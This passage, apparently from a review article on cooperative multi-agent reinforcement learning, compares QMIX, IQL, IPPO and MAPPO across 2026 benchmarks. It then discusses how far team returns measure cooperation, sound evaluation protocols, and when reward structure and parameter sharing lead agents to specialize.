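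Sharing weights between agents affects the scores of all these methods. Papoudakis and colleagues found that, averaged over the nine algorithms, shared networks gave higher returns in every environment except the payoff games. The gain was largest where rewards were rare. Most of the scores in this section, including IQL's, come from teams with shared networks.

### Where the ranking stands in 2026

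Three benchmarks from 2026 put MAPPO or IPPO in front. They disagree about QMIX, and only one of them includes IQL.

TABX is a battle simulator by Lee and colleagues. Its units see only a fan-shaped area ahead of them and have to turn to look elsewhere. They cannot choose a target, because an attack hits whatever stands in a zone in front of the unit. Lee and colleagues trained IQL, QMIX, IPPO and MAPPO for 50 to 100 million steps, with five runs each. MAPPO and IPPO had high win rates in most of the eight scenarios. QMIX did better than IQL in several, which agrees with the older SMAC results. One of the hardest scenarios was grid, where several strong enemies stand close together and the agents must agree on which to attack first. When the trained teams fought one another, MAPPO had the best average result.

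#### Production robots

*AssemblyGrid v1* (Bahrpeyma, Heik and Reichelt, 2026) simulates a factory cell in which robot arms on a grid pass material to their neighbors and assemble products. Each robot acts on local information. Delivering a product earns the largest reward, and steps along the way earn smaller ones. In the Flow scenarios, single robots carry out operations in sequence. In Coalition, every operation needs two to four neighboring robots at once. In Concurrency, two branches of work can run in parallel before a joint final step.

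The table gives the average number of products delivered per 400-step episode, over ten training runs per learned method. The last column gives the results for simple hand-written rules that also use only local information.

| Scenario | QMIX | IPPO | MAPPO | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, easy | 0.18 | 21.85 | 22.98 | 21.28 |
| Flow, medium | 0.00 | 26.87 | 28.78 | 27.68 |
| Flow, hard | 0.14 | 15.23 | 36.04 | 38.20 |
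| Coalition, easy | 0.03 | 3.44 | 16.09 | 17.68 |
| Coalition, medium | 0.00 | 3.00 | 11.21 | 14.86 |
| Coalition, hard | 0.00 | 2.11 | 3.79 | 3.86 |
| Concurrency, easy | 0.00 | 7.08 | 10.67 | 10.06 |
| Concurrency, medium | 0.00 | 4.45 | 14.54 | 17.74 |
| Concurrency, hard | 0.00 | 1.04 | 6.89 | 18.50 |

MAPPO outperformed IPPO in every scenario, most clearly where robots had to work together or the grid was large. Its critic also predicted returns much better than IPPO's local critic. Robots following the hand-written rules still delivered more than those trained with MAPPO in six of the nine scenarios.

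QMIX's scores in the study by Bahrpeyma and colleagues don't show what the method can do. They trained QMIX without a separate target network, which normally stabilizes learning. The loss grew more than tenfold in 70 of the 90 runs, and 84 of the trained teams delivered nothing. Some runs improved for a while before collapsing, but the study scored only the last checkpoint. Papoudakis and colleagues used the best checkpoint, which would have given such runs higher scores. Bahrpeyma and colleagues decline to rank the algorithms from these results.

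#### Team battles

QMIX did much better in MARL-BattleGrounds, where two teams of five fight, each with five different classes, including a healer, a heavily protected warrior and a fragile mage. Hawili and colleagues trained six learning methods for up to 250 million game steps, then had them and three scripted opponents play 7,200 games against one another. They rated the entrants on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 76% of games that aren't draws.

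IPPO with a recurrent network came first with a rating of 1,441 points. PQN-VDN, a Q-learning method that adds the agents' values as VDN does, came second, followed by recurrent versions of MAPPO and QMIX. Four of the five methods below recurrent IPPO had ratings between 1,240 and 1,359. IPPO and MAPPO without recurrent networks came fifth and sixth, so an agent's memory made more difference than the choice between a local and a centralized critic.

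A study that stopped after 40 million steps would have ranked QMIX first by average margin against the scripted opponents. All six methods were still losing on average at that point, QMIX by the least (1.7 points per game) and IPPO without memory by the most (12.5). By the end of training, recurrent IPPO won 579 of 600 games against the same opponents and was the only method still clearly improving.

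The methods were also trained on different rewards. Recurrent IPPO and MAPPO agents earned some rewards individually, for example for their own damage, while QMIX learned from the team's total. Individual rewards directly reflect each agent's contribution, which QMIX has to infer.

Hawili and colleagues tuned all the methods with 84 shorter runs. No change to the PPO settings helped enough to adopt, but QMIX improved with larger rewards, more frequent target updates and more training per step. The final ratings come from one training run per method. The error bars reflect only the variation between games played by the same trained teams, so a second training run could change a rating by more than they show.

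## How far team scores measure cooperation

A high win rate shows that a team has solved a task, but not that its agents responded to each other or to what they observed. Agents that don't observe their surroundings can win some benchmark battles, and teams with the same return can behave quite differently.

### Winning without observations

If a task always starts in the same state, and a joint action always has the same effect in a given state, no policy can beat the best fixed sequence of joint actions. Agents therefore don't need observations to get the best possible score. Researchers call a policy that follows a fixed sequence open-loop, and one that responds to observations closed-loop.

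SMAC comes close to this case because each map always has the same units in the same starting positions. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) trained MAPPO and QMIX agents that received only their identifier and the current time step. MAPPO's critic and QMIX's mixing network still used the full state during training.

On several maps, including 2s3z and 3s5z, these open-loop MAPPO agents won as often as agents with normal observations. On 8m vs 9m and 27m vs 30m they did clearly worse but still had high win rates. They learned nothing on 2c vs 64zg, but open-loop QMIX agents did well there. Open-loop agents failed with both methods on only four maps: 5m vs 6m, 6h vs 8z, 3s5z vs 3s6z and corridor.

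Yu and colleagues compared MAPPO with QMIX on the seven harder maps, which include those four, so part of that comparison tests how agents respond to a battle. But agents can often win 27m vs 30m with a memorized sequence of actions, so MAPPO's 55-percentage-point lead over QMIX on that map may have more to do with finding a good sequence than with reacting to events.

Ellis and colleagues also trained a network to predict the Q_tot of a trained QMIX team from the time step alone. The error was 5–10% of the average value for most of an episode, and about 15% at its peak. Battles on these maps evidently unfold in much the same way each time, though the trained agents may still have used their observations.

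Partial observability also matters little in SMAC, because an agent that walks into firing range can see its target without a teammate's help. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful only if one agent observes something relevant to a teammate's choice that the teammate cannot work out alone.

### SMACv2 and hidden enemies

SMACv2 keeps the battles but draws new teams and starting positions for every episode. Each team has three unit types in random proportions. On some maps the agents start at random places on one side, with the enemies mirrored on the other, while on others they start in the center, with enemies along the four diagonals. Each unit type also has its sight and attack ranges from the original game, instead of all types sharing the same ranges.

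On the SMACv2 maps, an agent doesn't know in advance what unit it will control or where it will start, so a memorized sequence of actions is of little use. The open-loop policy failed on every one of these maps. In the prediction test, hiding all features raised the error by at least 12% of the average value on the SMACv2 maps, compared with at most 7% on the original maps.

The ranking of methods changed as well. QMIX generally did better than MAPPO over 10 million steps. It was far ahead on two maps, and on the others it learned faster but finished at a similar level. MAPPO was still improving on several maps when training ended, so longer training might have changed the ranking. MAPPO and IPPO performed almost identically. Each method had only three training runs, so small differences in these results mean little.

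Ellis and colleagues added a harder version to make partial observability meaningful. The first agent to see an enemy can observe it normally. Each teammate can see that enemy with probability p, and otherwise cannot see it even at close range. The agents also lose the list of valid actions, which would reveal which enemies are within reach. With p = 1, six agents came close to solving some maps against five enemies. With p = 0, they struggled to reach even modest win rates, and p = 0.5 was hardly better. Only enemy visibility changes with p, so the difference in win rates between p = 1 and p = 0 shows how much a team loses when its members cannot pass on what they see. This loss was generally smaller for QMIX than for MAPPO.

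### Conventions that fail with new partners

A team can also score well because its members have adapted to each other. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) designed a game in which four agents each choose an action at every step and predict the choices of the other three. All four share a reward for correct predictions, and each agent observes only what its two neighbors did in the previous step. The game should therefore reward agents that learn to model their teammates.

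The researchers trained IPPO agents with and without memory, then trained "blind" agents that received no observations. The blind agents did almost as well because the team settled on fixed, predictable patterns of actions. The researchers then replaced two of the four trained agents with programs that followed their own patterns.

| Agents | Score with training partners | Score with two new partners |
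|---|---|---|
| With memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Without memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Blind, with memory | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Blind, without memory | 9.23 | 4.62 |

Tessera and colleagues trained new agents alongside two such programs, which started each episode at a random point in their cycles. Agents with memory learned to follow the cycles, so the learning algorithm was not the problem. Agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed.

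A convention is a good way to cooperate if the same agents always work together, as the team return in a Dec-POMDP assumes. The return doesn't measure how well they would work with other agents. Conventions are unusually easy to form in the prediction game, but blind agents also earned substantial returns on some simulated robots in which separate agents control different body parts.

### An audit of 37 scenarios

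The same group followed up in 2026 with *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, which tests whether trained agents use memory and respond to teammates. The group trained IPPO and MAPPO, each with and without recurrent networks, on 37 scenarios. These included particle tasks, Hanabi, simulated robots, and SMAX, a faster remake of SMAC with original and SMACv2-style maps. The largest number came from two versions of Overcooked, a game in which cooks share a kitchen.

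They counted memory as useful in a scenario only if recurrent agents earned significantly higher returns than agents without memory and also drew on their history when choosing actions. To measure the use of history, they computed

I(h; a | o) / H(a | o)

where o is the agent's current observation, h its history and a its action. H is the uncertainty about the action that remains when one knows the observation, and I is the part of that uncertainty that the history removes. For example, suppose an observation leaves an agent equally likely to go left or right, which is an uncertainty of one bit. The measure is 1 if the history always settles the choice. It is 0.1 if the history reduces the uncertainty to 0.9 bits, and recurrent MAPPO agents reached about this level in the particle task Speaker-Listener.

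Three similar measures describe how agents affect each other:

- Private information is the extent to which one agent's history and observation help to predict a teammate's action, beyond what the teammate itself knows.
- Synchronous coupling is the extent to which two agents' actions at the same step go together, beyond what their current observations explain.
- Temporal influence is the extent to which one agent's past helps to predict a teammate's next action, beyond the teammate's own past.

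The researchers compared each value with the average after shuffling the agents' actions within each episode, and counted the property as present if the real value was higher. The table shows how many scenarios met each criterion.

| Tasks | Memory raised returns | Private information | Synchronous coupling | Temporal influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle tasks | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
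| SMAX, original maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Simulated robots | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi, two players | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| All | 16 of 37 | 26 of 37 | 24 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

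The three particle tasks were the only set in which every scenario met all four criteria. Memory raised returns in 16 of the 37 scenarios. This count depends only on the returns, because the history measure exceeded the shuffled average in all 37 and so excluded none.

Memory helped on all nine original SMAX maps. This is compatible with the success of open-loop policies on SMAC, because an open-loop policy depends on the time step, and a recurrent network can keep track of time while a memoryless one cannot. Some of the benefit of memory may therefore come from counting steps rather than remembering enemies.

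The other three columns are less reliable. The private-information measure should in theory be zero everywhere. An agent's policy depends only on its own history and observation, so once those are known, a teammate's information can't help predict the agent's action. The positive values must come from estimating the measure with limited data. If the estimate doesn't fully account for what the agent knows, a teammate's similar information will appear to add something. The shuffled data can't correct for this, because shuffling also breaks the link between an agent's observations and its own actions.

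The history measure has a similar error. Its true value for a network without memory is zero, but memoryless IPPO agents scored 0.07 on the SMAX map 3s5z, while recurrent MAPPO agents scored 0.05. Temporal influence can really be above zero, because one agent's action can change what a teammate observes next. But a scenario counted as positive if any agent under any training method exceeded the shuffled average, so the counts are more likely to be too high than too low.

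As the researchers point out, all four criteria describe what IPPO and MAPPO agents learned, not what the tasks require. In Hanabi, players must infer their own cards from hints, but memory made no significant difference. The current observation may have been enough, since in the group's 2025 experiments it included the whole discard pile, or these algorithms may have failed to learn a strategy that uses memory. A stronger algorithm might therefore give different results on these criteria.

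### Similar returns from different behavior

*Coordination Matters* more directly examines the behavior that produces the return. In its task, agents choose jobs on a grid, travel to them and carry them out. If several agents choose the same job at the same time, the closest one gets it and the others must idle for that step. This rule gives three measures: conflicts (jobs that more than one agent chose), forced idling (the number of agents that had to idle) and assignment diversity (the number of different jobs that agents ended up with).

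If five agents choose jobs 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, there is one conflict, two idle agents and a diversity of three. If they choose 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, there are two conflicts, but idling and diversity stay the same. Every agent that chooses a job either gets it or idles, so for a given number of choosing agents, more idling means less diversity.

The researchers compared up to nine methods on nine versions of the task, giving 276 pairs of methods. In 121 pairs, the returns were within 1% of each other. In 38 of those, one method had at least twice as much forced idling as the other, and in 31, one had at least twice as many conflicts. With three agents and six jobs on the smallest grid, for example, MAPPO had a return of 215.2 and MAA2C, a simpler actor-critic method, had 213.8, but MAPPO's agents had 0.053 conflicts per decision and MAA2C's had 0.207.

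These gaps don't necessarily mean that one team is much better at cooperating. An agent that loses a conflict wastes only one step, so conflicts do little harm, and a twofold difference between two small numbers can be small in absolute terms. Many of the 276 comparisons also repeat one another. As in the football drills, agents see the full state, and MAPPO and IPPO had identical returns in seven of the nine versions.

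The researchers next tested whether the agents collided because the reward gave them little reason not to. They retrained three methods with a penalty for every agent that lost a conflict. Conflicts fell by 12% for QMIX, 4% for IQL and 22% for a centralized method, while returns excluding the penalty changed by less than 0.4%. QMIX still had about half as many conflicts per decision as IQL, so the reward explains only part of the difference between methods.

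In foraging, independent learners did better on the measures. With two agents that saw the whole grid, IQL earned a return of 0.994 and MAPPO 0.984, both close to the maximum of 1. But IQL's agents made 65% fewer failed attempts to load food and collected 16% more food per step. When the agents had a limited view, IQL's rate of failed attempts was about half of MAPPO's, and its agents again collected food faster. The returns hardly reflect these differences because both teams collected nearly all the food before time ran out.

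Interference can be low because robots are doing very little. In a small warehouse with four robots, other robots blocked only 0.16% of the forward moves that MAPPO's robots attempted, compared with 2.27% for IPPO. MAPPO's robots avoided each other because they did almost nothing, making 0.12 deliveries per episode against 2.71 for IPPO. This probably has more to do with the settings than with MAPPO itself, which did well in the warehouse tests of Papoudakis and colleagues. The paper that introduced the new measures used default settings for MAPPO and IPPO, but tried several learning rates and exploration schedules for the value-based methods.

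None of these measures can detect specialization. Assignment diversity is high when agents choose different jobs at the same moment, even if every agent does every kind of job over time. The jobs in this task are also all alike, so agents have nothing to specialize in.

### What a sound comparison reports

Returns, conflict rates and other measures vary between training runs of the same method. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) reviewed 75 papers published from 2016 to 2022 and found that a third gave no estimate of uncertainty. Published win rates for QMIX on the same map differed widely, even between papers that used the same game version and training length.

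They also did the re-analysis that erased QMIX's lead over VDN. When they kept only two easy, two medium and two hard SMAC maps, VDN matched QMIX's performance and learned faster. They recommend that benchmark designers fix the set of tasks and that researchers use more than one benchmark.

Their protocol sets these defaults:

| Item | Default |
|---|---|
| Training runs | 10 per method and task |
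| Training length | 2 million steps for methods with a replay buffer, 20 million for on-policy methods |
| Tests during training | 32 episodes every 10,000 steps |
| Final score | 320 episodes with the best joint policy found in training |
| Summary across tasks | Interquartile mean with a 95% confidence interval |
| Tuning | The same computing budget for every method, including baselines |

A run of 2 million steps has 200 tests, and the best score is likely to be partly due to luck. The protocol therefore tests the chosen policy again on 320 episodes, ten times as many as in each earlier test.

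Gorsane and colleagues combine tasks by rescaling the returns on each one so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The interquartile mean is the average of the scores left after discarding the top and bottom quarters. If eight runs have win rates of 0, 10, 80, 82, 84, 86, 90 and 96%, the ordinary mean is 66%, although no run came close to that figure. The interquartile mean, the average of the middle four, is 83%. It is steadier than the ordinary mean but leaves out the two runs that failed, so a comparison should also show the spread of the runs.

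The confidence interval comes from the stratified bootstrap. This method draws a new set of runs at random from the existing ones, separately for each task and allowing repeats, and recomputes the interquartile mean. After many repetitions, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

False discoveries are common when methods are compared using few runs and no confidence intervals. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a 2021 analysis by Agarwal and colleagues of a set of Atari games, in which comparing averages from five runs per game led to false positives more than half the time. This is expected because when two methods are equally good, each will have the higher average by chance in about half of all comparisons.

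Many comparisons of QMIX, MAPPO and IQL use six or fewer runs per method, below the standard of ten. The 2026 audit of 37 scenarios followed most of the protocol, using 10 runs, 32 test episodes and interquartile means.

In October 2026, papers still differed in how they accounted for variation between runs. *TANDEM* (2026), which studies centralized and local critics, trained one policy per method and tested it on 100 new episodes. Its significance test can show that one trained policy beats another, but a second training run might reverse the order, and the paper states that its comparisons depend on its single random seed. *GARDEN* (2026), which concerns automatic reward design, trained agents with the same 10 seeds for every reward and reported the mean and standard error. However, it ran each reward search only once, so its error bars don't include the chance that another search would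 have found a better or worse reward.

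## What makes a trained team specialize

Training produces specialists when the reward favors different behavior across agents and their networks can express and learn it. Identical agents can reach the maximum return when the reward doesn't favor specialists, but when it does, a team whose networks can't produce different behavior earns less than the task allows. The reason a trained team shows little specialization can't be determined from its score alone.

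### Rewards that favor different behavior

*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) works out which rewards give specialists an advantage. In its model, each agent divides one unit of effort among several tasks. An inner function turns the agents' efforts on a task into a score for that task, and an outer function turns the task scores into the team reward. The heterogeneity gain is the best reward the team can reach when each agent chooses its own division of effort, minus the best it can reach when all agents must use the same division.

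Suppose two robots search two rooms. A second robot in the same room finds nothing new, so each room's score is the larger of the two robots' efforts there. The team reward is the lower of the two room scores. If each robot takes one room, the reward is 1. If both must divide their effort in the same way, the reward is at most 0.5, so specializing gains the team 0.5.

Now suppose the tasks are two heavy shelves that move only when both robots push, so a shelf's score is the smaller of the two efforts. Two robots that each split their effort evenly between the shelves score 0.5 on each, while two specialists score 0 on both. No other division of effort scores higher than the even split, so the gain is 0.

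The difference is how the inner function responds to uneven effort. A function is Schur-convex if its value never falls when agents spread the same total effort less evenly, and Schur-concave if its value never rises. The larger of two efforts is Schur-convex (it is 1 for efforts of 1 and 0, but 0.5 for two efforts of 0.5), and the smaller is Schur-concave. Amir and colleagues prove that a Schur-concave inner function gives a gain of 0, whatever the outer function. If the inner function is strictly Schur-convex and the outer function rises with every task score, the gain is positive unless identical agents do best only by all working on a single task.

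Suppose a task's score is the sum of the agents' squared efforts on it, and the team reward is the sum of the scores. Two agents earn 1 + 1 = 2 whether they work on the same task or on different tasks, so specialists have no advantage. If the outer function instead adds the square roots of the scores, specialists still earn 2, but agents that divide their effort identically earn only √2 (about 1.41), whatever the division. Specialists thus do best when the inner function favors concentrated effort and the outer function favors balance across tasks.

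The table gives the gains for two agents and two tasks, calculated from formulas that Amir and colleagues derived for any number of agents and tasks. The first figure applies when agents can split their effort between tasks, and the second when each agent must put all its effort into one task.

| Team reward | Task score: smaller effort | Task score: average effort | Task score: larger effort |
|---|---|---|---|
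| Lower task score | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 1 |
| Average task score | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Higher task score | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The middle cell of the top row shows that indivisible effort alone can create a gain, because identical agents that cannot split their effort all do the same task and leave the other undone.

Amir and colleagues then trained teams on these rewards. In a one-step game with four agents and four tasks, the learned gains matched the formulas. In a navigation task, where effort depended on how close agents came to several goals, the gain was positive only when each task's score was the larger effort and the team reward was the lower or average task score, as the theory predicts. Some measured gains were negative, which the theoretical gain cannot be, because agents that are free to differ can still behave alike. The negative values therefore reflect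 the difficulty of learning, not the reward.

They also searched for rewards that favor specialists, using Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search (HetGPS). This method trains one team with separate networks and another with a shared network, adjusts the environment's parameters to widen the difference between their returns, and repeats. Different parameters set the curvature of the inner and outer functions. For example, with two agents, two tasks and an averaging outer function, one of the inner functions they used gives no gain at a setting of 0 and a gain of at least 0.38 at a setting of 2.

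Starting from plain averages, the search made the inner function more convex and the outer function more concave, the combination the theory favors. This is a good check on the theory, but the search could adjust only those two parameters. The theory also treats agents as interchangeable, so it doesn't cover teams in which one member is better at a task. Amir and colleagues leave open how the physics of an environment changes the gain.

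A team can obtain a positive gain without separate networks. When Amir and colleagues let agents with a shared network sense one another, the agents began to behave differently and obtained the gain.

### A game that pays for acting differently

Sharing a policy can make the best result impossible if observations don't distinguish the agents. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a one-step game called XOR. Two agents each choose action 1 or 2, and the team earns 1 if the actions differ and 0 if they match.

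Suppose both agents use one random policy that picks action 1 with probability α and receives no agent identifier. The expected reward is

α(1 − α) + (1 − α)α = 2α(1 − α)

which is at most 0.5, at α = 0.5. With separate policies, one agent can always play 1 and the other always 2, for a reward of 1. Learning leads there too. If agent 2 plays action 1 with probability b, then action 1 is worth 1 − b to agent 1 and action 2 is worth b. As soon as one agent leans toward an action, the other gains by leaning the opposite way. The same values apply to IQL with separate networks, although both agents may lean the same way at first and switch together for a while.

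The loss from sharing one policy grows quickly with team size. In a game from Kuba and colleagues, an even number n of agents choose between 0 and 1. The team earns 1 if the first half all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the reverse, and 0 otherwise. Agents with separate policies can earn 1. If they share one policy that chooses 1 with probability p, the expected reward is 2p^(n/2)(1 − p)^(n/2), which peaks at 2/2^n when p = 0.5. Two agents can earn 0.5, as in the XOR game, but eight can earn only about 0.008. This result requires that the agents have no identifiers, because a shared network that receives identifiers can assign each agent its own action.

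#### What VDN and QMIX learn in this game

Fu and colleagues prove that no method that satisfies IGM can represent the payoffs of the XOR game, where the joint actions (1, 2) and (2, 1) are both best. For individual values to allow both, each agent must value its two actions equally, but then (1, 1) would also count as best, although it pays 0.

VDN's additive fit is the extreme case. The payoffs average 0.5 both overall and for each action of each agent, so if all joint actions are weighted equally, VDN values every one at 0.5 and gives the agents no reason to prefer any.

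QMIX can do better. Rashid and colleagues give the best monotonic fits for an equivalent game, in which the team earns 1 for matching actions. Each fit correctly values one solution at 1 and assigns 1/3 to the other three joint actions, for a total squared error of (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 2/3. Agents that follow these values choose the solution valued at 1, so they specialize even though QMIX undervalues the other solution.

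But other fits have the same error. In the XOR game, QMIX can assign 2/3 to (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1), and 0 to (2, 2). To produce these values, both agents must prefer action 1, so they both choose it and get no reward. With equal weight on all joint actions, the outcome therefore depends on which fit training reaches.

Data from the agents' own play removes this ambiguity. Suppose both agents prefer action 1 and each tries action 2 a tenth of the time. The failing pair (1, 1) then makes up 81% of the data. When each pair is weighted by its frequency, the lowest error a monotonic fit can reach is 0.147 if it ranks (1, 1) highest and 0.081 if it ranks (1, 2) highest, so fitting favors a switch to (1, 2). After the switch, most of the data are successes and these errors become 0.081 and 0.009, so the agents stay with (1, 2).

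When Fu and colleagues trained VDN, QMIX and QPLEX on data from ε-greedy play, each learned a value close to 1 for one of the two solutions, although the values of other joint actions remained wrong. The teams therefore specialized even though the methods could not represent the payoffs. Teams would not specialize if the agents shared a network without identifiers, because both agents would have identical values and, apart from exploration, take the same action.

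Value decomposition did worse in Bridge, a longer version of the game. Two agents start at opposite ends of a bridge that only one can cross at a time, so one must step aside. Each loses reward in proportion to its distance from its goal. Policy gradient methods reached the best possible score, −0.48, both with separate networks and with a shared network that received identifiers. A shared policy without identifiers scored −0.64, QMIX −1.18 and QPLEX −1.48. Each figure comes from only three runs, and the results for QMIX and QPLEX varied widely between runs. Fu and colleagues attribute both methods' failures to the limits of value decomposition.

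### Why identifiers may not be enough

A shared network that receives identifiers may still fail to learn a different policy for each agent. Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *HyperMARL* with two games for teams of up to 16 agents, one that rewards agents for choosing different actions and one that rewards them for choosing the same action. Agents observed the team's previous joint action, and every method used the same simple policy gradient algorithm. The table shows average rewards over 10 runs, where 1 is the maximum.

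| Game | Agents | Separate networks | Shared, no identifier | Shared with identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different actions | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Different actions | 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Different actions | 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Same action | 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Same action | 4 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Same action | 16 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

One game requires agents to choose different actions and the other requires them to choose the same action, and the best arrangement for one is the worst for the other. In the different-action game with 16 agents, identifiers roughly doubled the shared network's reward, but it still earned only a fifth of what separate networks earned. Identifiers also made agents worse at choosing the same action, because the network had to learn to ignore them.

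Tessera and colleagues traced the failure to conflicting updates. In the game that rewards different actions, agents that share weights often see the same thing but need to respond differently, so one agent's update partly undoes another's. The researchers measured the angle between the agents' updates and found that the updates pointed in opposing directions when the network received both observations and identifiers.

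When the network received only the identifiers, without observations, the updates were almost at right angles, so they hardly affected one another. This network scored higher than the one with full input at every team size. Mixing observations with identifiers evidently caused part of the problem. Removing observations isn't a general solution, though, because most tasks require agents to respond to what they see.

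### Evidence on sharing in larger tasks

In StarCraft, by contrast, a shared network with identifiers usually beats separate networks. Fu and colleagues compared three versions of MAPPO on ten SMAC maps, and the table shows the median win rate over six runs, in percent, on five of those maps.

| Map | Shared, no identifier | Shared with identifier | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5m vs 6m | 35.3 | 89.1 | 44.4 |
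| 3s5z vs 3s6z | 42.3 | 84.4 | 37.8 |
| corridor | 92.6 | 100.0 | 82.2 |
| 6h vs 8z | 79.9 | 88.3 | 11.4 |
| MMM2 | 92.3 | 90.6 | 13.0 |

Fu and colleagues suspect that separate networks perform worse because they have more parameters. Each network also learns from only one agent's experience. The version with identifiers has the same figures as the MAPPO results Yu and colleagues had already published, so differences in implementation could explain part of its lead.

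In football, separate networks won 92.4% of easy counterattacks, compared with 79.5% for a shared network with identifiers. In the run, pass and shoot drill, they won 78.8%, compared with 66.6% for the shared network. They did slightly worse on corners. Each agent earned its own reward in these runs, so the results don't transfer directly to teams that learn from a common reward.

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) studied the control of robot hands, groups of quadrotor drones, traffic and power-grid voltage rather than games. Sharing parameters lowered the return on average. It also made teams less able to withstand disturbances, such as noisy observations, and to recover from them. In further tests on particle tasks, SMAC and simulated robots, sharing improved results only on SMAC.

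The study reports 82,620 experiments, counting each evaluation of a trained team as one. The researchers tested each team in 27 ways: once in normal conditions, 13 times under a disturbance and 13 times after one. They used MAPPO, HAPPO and MADDPG, an actor-critic method for continuous actions, so the results don't directly cover QMIX or IQL. They recommend sharing parameters among agents of the same kind and using separate networks for agents of different kinds.

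In *Prism*, Kim, Oh and Kim (2026) found that QMIX with one shared network outperformed QMIX with separate networks on foraging tasks and SMACv2. Agents in these tasks mostly do best by acting alike, for example by attacking the nearest enemy together. Separate networks did better on simulated robots whose body parts are controlled by different agents, but there Kim and colleagues used an actor-critic method instead of QMIX.

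Agents of the same type may need separate policies too. LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, trained two drones that chase targets and two observers that spot targets for them. The average reward was −4 when the drones shared one policy and the observers shared another. Four separate policies averaged 125, with a standard deviation of 142. The reward with shared policies stayed below 0 throughout training, so they may have failed for reasons other than a lack of specialization.

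#### Exploration under a shared policy

Sharing a network can also spread the effects of exploration. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on a grid, where each repeatedly played the Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbors. In this game two cooperators do better than two defectors, but each player gains by defecting. All agents used one deep Q-network. Its input was the last action of the agent and of each neighbor, with no agent identifier, so there were only 2^5 = 32 possible inputs.

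Cooperation fell steadily as exploration increased, and fell further when defection earned a higher reward. The difference between the learned values of cooperating and defecting shrank toward zero, so the network became less able to tell the two actions apart. Adding the current exploration level and the stage of training to the input kept cooperation stable. These inputs resemble the fingerprint that stabilized experience replay for IQL.

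Weng and Lee also split the agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. The level of temptation at which cooperation broke down then stopped falling at high exploration and partly recovered. They see this as evidence that sharing one network widely causes the collapse. But the grouped agents cooperated much less from the start, so they had to define collapse as cooperation below 15% for the groups and below 55% for the single network. The study doesn't measure specialization, and it is weak evidence about teams that share a reward because its agents earned individual payoffs, which reward defection.

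### Ways to share without making agents alike

Several methods try to let agents differ while keeping the extra training data that parameter sharing provides. The simplest is to share within groups. Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, group agents automatically by their abilities and goals and give each group one network. They found that the effect of sharing among all agents depended heavily on the environment. The grouping relies on data from the start of training, which may not represent what agents do later. When Kim and colleagues tested this method, it did worse than a single shared network on foraging and SMACv2 and gave inconsistent results on simulated robots.

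HyperMARL uses a hypernetwork, the kind of network that produces QMIX's mixing weights. This hypernetwork takes only an agent's identity as input and outputs the weights of that agent's policy, which takes only observations as input. During an update, HyperMARL averages over each agent's own experience before combining the agents' contributions, which reduces the conflict between them.

The simplest hypernetwork stores one separate row of weights per agent, which is the same as giving each agent its own network. Agents share parameters only when common layers help produce their weights. Tessera and colleagues tested HyperMARL on 22 scenarios with up to 30 agents and found it competitive with six other approaches. On a task where four agents must take complementary roles, it matched the returns of separate networks, and its agents differed from one another about as much. Shared networks with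 agent identifiers did much worse on that task.

Prism, a method by Kim and colleagues, splits each layer's weights into a set of patterns and a strength for each pattern. All agents share the patterns, but each agent has its own mask that weakens or switches off some of them. For ten agents and a layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs, giving each agent separate weights takes 10 × 64² = 40,960 numbers. Prism needs 2 × 64² for the patterns, 64 for their strengths and at most 10 × 64 for the masks, or at most 8,896 in total.

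The saving matters most for large teams. With 1,024 agents, masks and other additions for individual agents made up 15% of Prism's total size, compared with 32% for a method that prunes units from a shared network and 99.9% for one that masks individual weights. Prism matched or beat the other approaches on most tasks, over five runs each. Its training objective also includes a term that rewards agents for having different masks. Without this term, performance on a simulated four-legged robot fell substantially. Prism's agents therefore specialize partly because of this term, not only because of the team reward.

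In *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) use an algorithm that makes agents differ by a chosen amount. Each agent's action is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, and the algorithm rescales the individual part to reach that amount. Bettini et al. trained soccer teams of physically identical players, with a shared reward, against scripted opponents.

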